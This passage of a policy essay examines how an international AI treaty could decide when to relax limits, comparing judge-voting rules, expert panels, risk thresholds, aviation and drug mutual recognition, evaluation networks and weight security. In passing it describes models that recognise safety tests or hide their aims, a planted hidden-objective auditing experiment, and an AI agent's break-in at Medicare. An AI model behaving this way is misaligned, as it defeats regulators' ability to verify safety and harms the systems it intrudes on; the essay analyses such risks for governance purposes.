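Suppose two judges each approve 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and make their mistakes independently. If both must approve, $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of safe models and $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of unsafe ones pass. If one approval is enough, a model fails only when both judges refuse it, so 96% of safe models and 36% of unsafe ones pass. The last two columns of the table use the earlier example, in which a model has a 90% chance of being safe, a safe model is worth 1, and a ban is worth 0.

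| Rule | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Value if an unsafe model does harm of 20 | Value if it does harm of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Both of two must approve | 64% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Either of two is enough | 96% | 36% | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The two judges split on 32% of safe models and 32% of unsafe ones. A split is therefore not evidence either way, and officials remain 90% confident that the model is safe. At that confidence, approving is better only if an unsafe model would do less than nine times as much harm as a safe one does good. A treaty could reasonably require one judge's approval for models whose worst failure is modest and both judges' approval for the rest.

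All of this assumes that the two judges decide independently. If both rely on the same tests and read them the same way, they never disagree, and either two-judge rule passes 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, the same as one judge alone. If the second judge copies the first judge half the time and decides independently otherwise, requiring both approvals passes 72% of safe models and 12% of unsafe ones.

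MIRI's draft agreement has the United States and China each run a verification effort that relies on its own intelligence agencies. This should help to catch hidden chips, but it would help much less with checking alignment, because a model that recognises American tests may well recognise Chinese ones.

Judges may also favour their own side. Suppose each government approves 95% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones from its own companies, but only 50% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones from its rival's. If both must approve, 47.5% of safe models and 2.5% of unsafe ones pass, whichever country they come from. If either approval is enough, 97.5% of safe models and 52.5% of unsafe ones pass, which is hardly better than letting each government judge its own companies.

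Requiring both approvals also gives each government something to bargain with. Beijing could hold up a permit for an American model until Washington eased its chip controls. If Beijing refused nine models in ten regardless of the evidence, and the American judge was as good as the judges in the table, only 8% of safe models and 2% of unsafe ones would pass. The treaty would then be close to a capability cap, for reasons unrelated to safety.

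### More judges, or better ones

A network of safety institutes could share the decision. Governments launched one in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China. It compares testing methods but does not issue permits. If ten institutes as accurate as the judges in the table voted independently, a majority of six would approve 97% of safe models and 0.6% of unsafe ones. Requiring all ten to approve would block almost every unsafe model, but also 89% of safe ones.

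Real institutes would do much worse than the majority figures, because they share methods and would tend to miss the same things. Washington and Beijing also probably wouldn't let smaller countries outvote them on their own leading companies. A network might be more useful if its members ran tests separately and reported where their results differ.

Governments could instead appoint a panel of experts, though they would have to decide what to ask it. Finke considers having the panel estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. As printed, his rule would end the agreement if the agreement substantially lowered the risk, which must be a mistake. He expects governments to resist any such rule, because they might weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the panel, or be more or less cautious than the panel.

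The panel could also judge narrower questions, which Finke compares to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a \$1 million prize. Finke sketches several possibilities without recommending any. Developers might have to prove safety properties for a class of systems that offers much of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. Or they might have to build a capable model that well-paid testers could not provoke into harmful output within a fixed time, or a capable model whose every output researchers could explain.

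The result of such a test can depend heavily on its conditions. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. In a public challenge, several people succeeded within five days. A panel that saw only the first trial might have granted the permit.

A rule like the one for the Millennium Prizes in mathematics might help. A solver can collect a prize only after at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians have generally accepted the solution. A similar wait would give critics time to find flaws in a safety demonstration, but two years is a long time in AI, and companies would object to the delay.

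### A number instead of a vote

A numerical risk limit seems to need no judge. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Aircraft engineers can estimate this probability from the failure rates of parts they have tested for years. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. They began committing to these at the 2024 Seoul summit, where 16 companies signed safety commitments, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

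Even if a treaty sets a numerical limit on risk, its parties can disagree about whether a model meets it. Suppose the limit is a 2% chance of catastrophe, and three experts put the chance for a new model at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The model passes if the treaty uses the median estimate, 1%, but fails if it uses the average, 3.7%. The treaty would therefore need to specify how to combine estimates as well as the limit itself.

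*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding margins of safety when estimates are uncertain and setting thresholds through discussion among many interested groups. If governments wanted a tenfold margin in this example, the estimate would have to be 0.2% or less, and the model would fail either way.

Many companies estimate marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline, instead of total risk. They choose different baselines, which makes their claims hard to compare. The baseline can also rise with each release. If each new model is allowed to add up to 10% to the risk that existing models pose, ten models could raise it to $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times the original level, even if every permit were granted correctly. A treaty that used marginal risk would need to fix the baseline, perhaps at the date of signature.

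### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The best-known safety condition for AI does not specify who would decide whether it has been met. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They want the ban to stay until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control.

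The ban stays in place by default, but the statement provides no way to tell when scientists agree. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. If consensus means that nine researchers in ten put the chance below 1%, the field was far from it. Governments would also have to decide whom to survey, and many AI researchers work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban.

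MIRI suggests a consensus that alignment methods work. The signatories' condition is more demanding because it requires a consensus that superintelligence will be built safely, which also depends on the builder. Scientists might trust a method and still doubt that a particular company, under pressure from a rival, would apply it properly.

Public buy-in is even harder to define. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that in the institute's poll, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development. The poll is good evidence that the condition is unmet in the United States, but it does not establish how much support would be enough. It is also unclear how anyone would measure buy-in in China, where people may be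 wary of telling a pollster that they disagree with the leadership.

The signatories and critics quoted in the press release and in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* also disagree about what the condition means. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says the statement is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the condition because he did not see how research could proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". He would have stayed silent if the statement had said never. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had thought the clause was a compromise meant to appeal to people like Ball. thezvi, who also signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to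 an acceptable level. Signatories might therefore disagree by years about when to lift the ban.

### Finke's four tests

Finke proposes four tests for choosing among relaxation conditions. Accuracy is whether a condition tracks the real risk, even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met and trusts the evidence. Preservation of sovereignty is whether governments keep enough freedom to leave if they change their minds, and precedent is whether similar conditions have worked before. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

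He then grades seven kinds of condition.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
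| Better preparedness for AI risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers everything that reduces the risk from AI, including alignment research and society's ability to withstand cyberattacks and job losses. It is the only condition Finke grades "high" for accuracy, but his "medium" for verifiability looks generous. He writes that progress in research and resilience is hard to determine unambiguously, and that how best to judge preparedness is an open problem.

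The grade may be an average over very different things. One of his examples is whether a government has submitted a contingency plan in the required format, which anyone can check. A grade of "low" would be more accurate for whether alignment research has succeeded, because nobody can yet check that to a rival's satisfaction. This question matters most to people worried about losing control of AI.

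A crude sum shows how much the verifiability grade for preparedness matters. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, and the tests are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order of importance, preparedness comes first with 23, ahead of an absence of incidents with 21. If that grade fell to low, the two would tie. The weights are arbitrary, and Finke does no such sum.

The "high" rating for verifying an absence of incidents is also doubtful. Finke notes that it can be unclear whether to blame an AI system or its user, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find its own agent's break-in at Medicare. A poor rating for verifiability also undermines a good one for accuracy. If nobody can measure whether a condition has been met, the decision will depend on what the judges believe, and companies will work hard to influence that.

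### Five years to write the conditions

Finke recommends an agreement that limits training compute immediately and sets up a new organisation to propose later the conditions for relaxing the limit. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. The agreement would last five years. If the parties had not accepted the conditions by then, they could agree to extend it by two years or let it expire.

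Finke expects some governments to be too lax and others too strict, and does not want the organisation to impose either view, so the parties themselves must accept the conditions. He assumes that 33 governments have signed: China and the 32 members of NATO. If each had a 95% chance of accepting a given proposal, independently of the others, all 33 would accept it only about 18% of the time. If unanimity looks too unlikely, Finke suggests letting a subset of signatories decide. If that subset were the United States and China, the result would resemble MIRI's council.

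The two plans would still have opposite defaults. Under MIRI's draft, the limits stay if the two governments can't agree. Under Finke's plan, they expire unless governments agree to extend them, so a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait. Companies could also prepare for the expiry date, for example by building data centres, and would know when to lobby. Finke recognises both problems. They would be less serious if the limits on the most dangerous systems continued by default and only the others expired.

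Finke would also let a country leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He chose four months because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about that long, and he wants signatories to have time to respond if an outsider starts building one. This notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them.

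### Taking a permit back

Even good judges will approve some unsafe models. With the 90% starting confidence and two independent judges who must both approve, about 0.7% of approved models are unsafe. After 50 permits, there is a 29% chance that at least one went to an unsafe model. A treaty therefore needs a way to withdraw permits, and the rule for withdrawing a permit can differ from the rule for granting one.

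The Technical Body in MIRI's draft can pause an approved training run, but either council member can veto its decisions, so a government could apparently cancel a pause on its own company's run. The draft's emergency powers are a better model. If delay would be a security risk, the body's Director-General can change the compute thresholds at once, and the change lasts 30 days unless the council extends it.

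Drafters could treat permits the same way. Either government could suspend a permit for 30 days, and a longer suspension would require a further finding. A government might abuse this power to disrupt a competitor, so the treaty would have to cap the number of suspensions, much as MIRI's draft caps short-notice inspections at 20 a year. With a cap of two a year for each model, the 30-day suspensions would total at most 60 days.

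An incident would be a better trigger for suspension than a lack of incidents would be for relaxing the limits. A serious break-in is strong evidence that something is wrong with a model, while a quiet year under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them. Finke warns that somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. A short suspension while investigators look into the cause would limit the damage from a deliberate incident.

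Some permits are impossible to take back. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, copies will remain on computers all over the world. Judges would need much more confidence to allow publication than to allow the company to sell access.

### Pressure on the judges

The Director-General in MIRI's draft serves a four-year term, renewable once, and needs the support of both the American and Chinese governments for a second term. The two governments also fund the regular budget. A Director-General who wanted reappointment would hesitate to pause an American or Chinese model.

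An international inspectorate has come under political pressure before. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani said Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq under inspection. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, less than two years after they re-elected him unanimously. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get the job back.

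Giving officials a single, longer term would remove the hope of reappointment, which is why the president of the European Central Bank serves eight years and cannot serve again. Governments could also pay several years' budget in advance. Expert panels would need protection from their members' employers as well as from governments. A secret ballot might help, but it would make it harder for outsiders to spot members who voted for their employer's interests.

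### Agreeing on the goal first

Supporters of a treaty often reply that countries that share a goal can sign first and work out the rules later. Governments that wanted to avoid nuclear war built up their agreements over decades, from a partial test ban in 1963 to limits on missiles in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. By contrast, countries that began negotiating a pandemic treaty in 2021 never agreed on what it was for, and the text they adopted in 2025 commits them to little. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, similarly argued to Ball that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to implement.

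The ozone treaties are the best precedent for this approach. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to research, and the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. For AI, Finke would instead set limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later, because AI is developing too fast to leave unrestricted during the talks. He also hopes a few years under the limits would show how they affect safety research, and so help the new organisation write better conditions.

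Countries that share a goal may still disagree about who decides whether a condition has been met. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, and the Soviet Union replied with a plan to ban the weapons. Both said they wanted to prevent nuclear war, but they disagreed about whether inspections or disarmament should come first, and about whether the permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The United States and China could both want safe AI and still fail to agree on similar questions about inspections and enforcement.

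Postponing the conditions for lifting the limits reduces the incentive to write them. Once the limits are in force, a government that is content with the default if no conditions are agreed gains nothing by agreeing to any. The first agreement therefore has to specify that default, even if the standard of evidence can wait.

If a treaty has no terms for ending or leaving it, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally lets it end only when all parties consent. A country can't leave on its own unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A narrow exception covers a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a likely example is an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. An AI treaty with no exit terms would therefore keep its limits by default, as MIRI's draft does, but every member would have a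 veto over ending them.

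## Could states accept each other's AI approvals, as they do for aircraft and medicines?

Vetoes would cause less trouble if each government did not have to judge every model. Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's inspections or approvals in place of its own. Aviation and medicine have such arrangements, though they cover less than people often assume.

Accepting another state's approval saves time but removes the second review, which matters most when an unsafe model could do great harm. For such models, a government would need good reasons to rely on the other state's review alone.

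### What countries accept from each other in aviation

The Chicago Convention of 1944 led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets minimum standards for air travel. As an ICAO working paper explains, Article 33 of the convention requires each member to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that other members issue, provided the requirements for them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A Chinese airliner can therefore land in Mongolia without Mongolian engineers inspecting it first.

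Article 33 covers aircraft registered in another country. Before an airline can register a new kind of aircraft in its own country, that country's authority usually has to accept the design, which it does with a type certificate. Many small countries simply accept a large authority's certificate. The large authorities validate each other's certificates, which means the second authority reviews the first one's work and checks selected parts of the design itself.

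An agreement in force since 2011 governs how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validate each other's approvals. Each accepts some parts and minor changes approved by the other without further review. For a new airliner, the second authority concentrates on unusual features and differences between its rules and the first authority's. Validation can be quick because the second authority follows the work before the first has finished. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 on 8 March 2017, and EASA did so 19 days later.

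Authorities also check each other's competence. ICAO audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the FAA runs its own assessments. If the FAA finds a country's oversight inadequate, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It can also impose milder penalties. From 2021 to 2023, it stopped Mexican airlines from adding American routes but let them keep their existing ones.

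A government can withdraw its trust before anyone has proved a fault. Trager and colleagues give the example of Britain, which stopped its flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh after a Russian charter flight from that airport crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015.

### How the 737 MAX broke that trust

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing and relied on Boeing's account of the system, and EASA had relied on the FAA.

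After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the worldwide fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a failure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, China's regulator was the first to ground the aircraft. The FAA said on 12 March that it saw no basis for grounding it, then did so a day later, when satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths.

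| Authority | Date of grounding | Date it lifted the grounding | What it checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Boeing's changes and pilot training, with its own test flights |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | The flight controls as a whole, well beyond MCAS, with its own test flights |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | Boeing's redesign and pilot training, with its own test flights |

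EASA told the FAA that it would not delegate the review of Boeing's fix for the 737 MAX. After its own review, EASA set two conditions that the FAA had not. Pilots could switch off a false stall warning that might distract them, and they could not use the autopilot for certain high-precision landings until further work was done. China took another ten months to approve the fix, and its airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. Relations between Washington and Beijing were poor throughout, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to engineering concerns.

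In 2019, the FAA invited officials from nine other aviation authorities, including China's, to review how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. It is hard to imagine an AI regulator doing the same today. The panel concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, to assess it independently. The following year, Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers.

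Some of the trust has returned. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded the affected aircraft, and EASA adopted the FAA's order the same day. That decision was easy because no EU airline flew the affected version, and adopting a foreign grounding is safer than adopting a foreign approval.

### A Chinese jet in Europe

The C919, an airliner built by China's state-owned Comac, competes with the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320neo. China certified it in September 2022, and airlines there have carried passengers on it since 2023. But Western airlines cannot use it without EASA's approval, according to Up in the Sky's *Komt concurrent van Airbus en Boeing naar Europa?* (2026), a Dutch aviation report.

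China and the EU signed an aviation safety agreement, the legal basis for their cooperation, in May 2019, according to the Hong Kong news report *挑戰波音空巴 中國商飛C919獲歐洲試飛肯定* (HK01). In spring 2025 EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, estimated that certifying Comac's C919 would take three to six years, though he was confident that Comac would succeed. In November 2026, more than four years after China approved the aircraft, *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) still described European validation as a multi-year process.

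EASA has been testing the C919 itself. Two of its pilots flew the aircraft from Shanghai, and HK01 quotes a source saying that EASA found it safe apart from early problems that needed adjustment. Another source described software faults in how the crew and the aircraft interact, but no hardware defects. Chen (2026) reported in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* that by July the European pilots were finishing their flight tests, with no date for certification. All of this comes from unnamed people, some of whom may want the aircraft to succeed.

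European officials also want to know how the C919 ages. Chen (2026), in *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch*, expected the first deep maintenance checks to show this. Evidence is accumulating slowly because Comac delivered only 15 of the jets in 2025, after aiming for up to 75.

Politics may explain some of the delay, since EASA certifies Airbus's aircraft and Europe has no reason to speed up a competitor's approval. But Comac had never taken an airliner through European certification, and EASA had just learned from the MAX crashes how dangerous it can be to rely on another authority's review. A friendlier authority might still have taken years to do the same review.

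Other countries must then choose whose approval to accept. A Malaysia Airlines executive said the C919 would have better prospects with Western certification (Chen 2026, *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*). Nigeria was considering certifying the jet itself, according to HK01. Airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam already fly a smaller Comac jet, the C909, and have carried more than 700,000 passengers on it, by Wu's count. Chinese airlines also fly the C919 abroad, including daily to Mongolia. Countries in an AI agreement could divide in a similar way, with some accepting American regulators' approvals and others accepting Chinese regulators' approvals.

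The C919 is still easier for a foreign regulator to review than an AI model would be. EASA's pilots could fly the jet without learning how to build one, whereas a full inspection of a model may require access to its weights. Comac can also survive a review of three to six years because an airliner stays in production for decades, but a review that long would effectively block a frontier model, which would be outdated by the end.

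### Medicines: inspections but not approvals

American and European inspectors used to visit many of the same drug factories to check whether they followed good manufacturing practice, rules that cover hygiene, record-keeping and batch testing. In 1998 the two sides signed an agreement to recognise each other's inspections, but its section on medicines never took full effect. A revised version began to operate in November 2017.

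The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU assessed each other before relying on each other's inspections. The FDA examined the inspectorates of the EU's 28 members one at a time, reviewing their laws and inspection reports and observing audits. It accepted eight at first and the last in July 2019. Both sides kept the right to send their own inspectors when they had reason to.

The agreement does not cover drug approvals. A company that has won approval in the United States still has to apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which advises the European Commission on whether to allow the drug. Both governments still judge for themselves whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, which is a broader question than whether a factory follows the rules.

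The FDA and the EMA usually reach the same decision on new medicines. A team from the two agencies, led by Mwango Kashoki, compared their decisions on 107 applications between 2014 and 2016. The agencies agreed on 91% at first, and on 98% after companies had reapplied or appealed. When their decisions differed, the most common reason was that they disagreed about whether the drug worked. The next most common was that they had seen different data, often because the EMA received the application later and had results from more trials.

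These figures are a little less impressive than they look, because two agencies that each approved 90% of drugs at random would agree $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. The agencies also interpret many of the same trials in similar ways, so their agreement does not prove that both are right. But 98% agreement is good evidence that a company would rarely get a different decision on the other side of the Atlantic.

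Governments have kept separate approvals partly because a second review sometimes prevents serious harm. Companies sold thalidomide as a sedative in dozens of countries from the late 1950s, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects after their mothers took it. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, withheld approval and kept asking the company for better evidence. If the United States had accepted other countries' approvals, the drug would probably have been sold there too.

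Since 2024, Britain has offered a compromise on medicines. It decides faster on those already approved by one of seven trusted regulators, including the American, European and Japanese ones, but it can still say no. China's regulator is not among the seven.

Chinese drugs can still win approval abroad. In 2022 the FDA turned down sintilimab, a cancer drug whose main trial took place entirely in China, and asked for a trial that better represented American patients. A year later it approved another Chinese cancer drug, toripalimab, after sending inspectors to the factory. The FDA didn't have to trust the Chinese regulator, because its own staff could examine the trial data and the factory.

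### A shared standard for testing models

Judging by aviation and medicine, states can accept each other's approvals only if they use the same standard, can measure outcomes, let each other inspect their regulators, and can all learn from frequent small failures. Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part.

The closest thing to a shared standard comes from the network of safety institutes, which dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is still not a member. Britain coordinates the network in 2026, and its AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists principles on which the members agree. For example, evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, and report their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.

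The network has run three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

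All three were exercises in how to test, and no model's release depended on the results. The UK AI Security Institute lists nine participants in the third, not including the United States. But the American member of the network, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026), will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

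The American and British institutes have worked together more closely outside these exercises. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and each also ran its own tests. This cooperation is useful, but recognition would require an institute to accept the other's examination in place of its own, which neither did.

In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It mostly covers capability tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and "propensity" tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Alignment is mainly a question of propensity. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it sets no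 passing score for a permit.

Even for capability tests, two institutes could both follow the guide and report different scores. Evaluators should always grade models by the same criteria, but they may need different prompts to bring out each model's best performance. If one institute found that a model could plan a cyberattack and the other found that it could not, the first would probably be right, because tests are more likely to miss an ability than to detect one that isn't there. A treaty could adopt the rule that a positive finding overrides a negative one, but states would then be relying on whichever institute tried harder instead of accepting each other's approvals.

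Secrecy makes a common standard even harder to achieve. The guide recommends keeping test questions private where possible, because a model that has trained on them will score too well. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold data on weapons and hacking, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A treaty on dangerous models would need tests in those areas most. Aviation authorities publish the rules an aircraft must meet, and a weak wing will still fail a strength test if its manufacturer knows the test in advance.

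The members plan to work on tests of agents next, which would fill one of the larger gaps. They have announced no comparable work on alignment.

### Too few outcomes to judge a regulator by

Governments can compare aviation authorities by counting crashes, and laboratories can test whether pills contain the right dose. An AI regulator's record would be much harder to assess. To be 95% confident that a foreign regulator passes fewer than 2% of unsafe models, a government would have to see it reject about $3/0.02 = 150$ unsafe models in a row. Developers probably release no more than a few dozen frontier models a year, and someone other than the regulator would have to determine which were unsafe.

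Governments could test each other's regulators before accepting their approvals. They could build models with hidden faults, mix them with ordinary ones, and see which faults each regulator found. Anthropic ran a small experiment of this kind in 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only send the model questions failed.

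If a foreign regulator caught 20 planted faults out of 20, a government could be 95% confident that the regulator would miss fewer than about 15% of similar ones. That isn't enough for a dangerous model, but it is much better than trusting the regulator without testing it. Faults that arise by themselves may be harder to find than those researchers know how to plant, so the regulator could miss more of them.

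Of the requirements, AI comes closest to meeting the one for small failures, as the incidents of 2026 showed. But the affected countries have no agreed right to investigate such incidents. After an air crash, the country where it happened leads the investigation, and the country that designed the aircraft has a right to take part. Ethiopia sent the MAX's flight recorders to France for analysis, so it did not have to depend on American investigators. Australia had to rely largely on what OpenAI told it to work out what happened in the Medicare break-in.

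Regulators may also learn less from AI incidents than from aviation incidents. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so finding a cracked part this year may prevent a crash in ten years. A developer replaces its best model within months, and the next model may fail differently. A model that hides its aims might produce no small failures to learn from.

### Watching the other side's regulator

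An AI regulator is easier to inspect than an AI model. Without seeing any model's weights, a visiting official could find out how many experts the regulator employs, what access they get to models, whether it has ever refused a permit, and whether a minister overruled it. The FDA did something similar with the European inspectorates, and a country could allow such visits without revealing much about its laboratories.

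The visitor would learn more by watching the regulator test a real model, but that is riskier. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that evaluations of a model's knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons can expose secrets about the weapons as well as the model. Joint safety research can also make models more capable, or help the weaker partner catch up. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and common protocols the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals.

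In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured the size of an explosion at each to see whether their methods agreed. Neither side had to show the other how its bombs worked. American and Chinese institutes could similarly run the same evaluation on a model whose weights are already public, such as one of DeepSeek's, and compare the results. This would show whether their methods agree without exposing a secret model. It would not show whether either institute would report honestly on a model that its own government valued, since a state could perform well in the exercise and then cheat when it mattered.

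### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose that governments set up an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and certify countries that meet them. National regulators would still license their own companies. The organisation would check that each country had adopted the standards in law and could enforce them, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities.

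The proposed standards could require countries to license the development of models above a compute threshold (the paper gives $10^{24}$ FLOP as an example), the companies that train large models, and data centres with more than perhaps 1,000 advanced chips. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. This would help most countries, since few could afford the experts. The scheme would exclude military and intelligence systems, which the proposal leaves to a separate and slower negotiation.

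Members would enforce the rules through trade. They would ban imports of goods that use AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chains, and might refuse to export AI chips to those countries. They could also require each member to impose these bans to keep its own certificate, so no one would need to organise new sanctions each time a country broke the rules. The bans would be simplest to apply to chips. Software is harder to trace than physical goods, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, and within a few years it may be difficult to find a product that no AI helped to design.

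The proposal deals well with the fear of spying, because international inspectors would not visit the leading laboratories, whose secrets would stay with their own governments. But a foreign government would then depend on the judgement of the home regulator, which may be reluctant to refuse a national champion. As one remedy, the paper suggests that a country could make its own checks abroad, as the FAA does, but it warns that this would be controversial and could make the international certificate less valuable.

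Certification could show Beijing that an American regulator has enough staff, follows the agreed procedure and punishes companies that break the rules. It would also fail to show that an AI system meets a safety condition if the procedure contains no reliable test of alignment, however well the regulator applies it. The FAA was among the world's most respected regulators when it certified the MAX. Trager and colleagues assume that states would first reach enough agreement on minimum standards, but states have not done so for alignment.

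Certification could work sooner for things that regulators already know how to examine, such as a laboratory's protection against theft, its filters against misuse and its reporting of incidents. Countries could accept each other's inspections of these without accepting each other's permits, as they do with drug factories. Britain, for example, might rely on an American security audit but still run its own tests before it allowed a model on the market. Allies would avoid some duplicated work, but each would still have to make the hardest judgement itself, which is whether a model is safe enough to permit.

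Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could start the organisation and let the trade rules draw others in. A group without China would have plenty of economic weight, and smaller countries might well join to keep their access to the group's markets. China would be harder to draw in because it makes its own models and increasingly its own chips, and it could offer smaller countries a certificate of its own. The trade rules might then create two separate markets, with no procedure for deciding whether a Chinese model was safe enough for the United States or an American model safe enough for China.

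## Can secure weights and sealed facilities stand in for proof of alignment?

Security is one of the few things regulators already know how to examine, so a treaty could require proof of security instead of proof of alignment. The developer would have to show that nobody can steal its model and that the model cannot escape. Inspectors would check locks, cables and staff lists, and the permit would depend on what they found.

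Containment means the physical, network and organisational barriers that keep a model and its weights inside a controlled facility. Developers already use it as one kind of argument in a safety case, but an agreement that accepted containment in place of proof of alignment would make it the whole case. The permit would probably cover only training and on-site use, since a model sold to the public is no longer contained. No government appears to have proposed such a treaty, though some companies already promise tighter security for more capable models.

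Security is an appealing substitute for proof of alignment because any competent inspector can recognize a badly guarded building, while a misaligned model can look just like an aligned one. Good security is also useful if the model turns out to be aligned, because someone who stole it could remove its safeguards.

### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, is the usual yardstick for weight security. It draws partly on interviews with about 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to seizing the site with troops. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each designed to stop a stronger attacker and each including the measures of the levels below.

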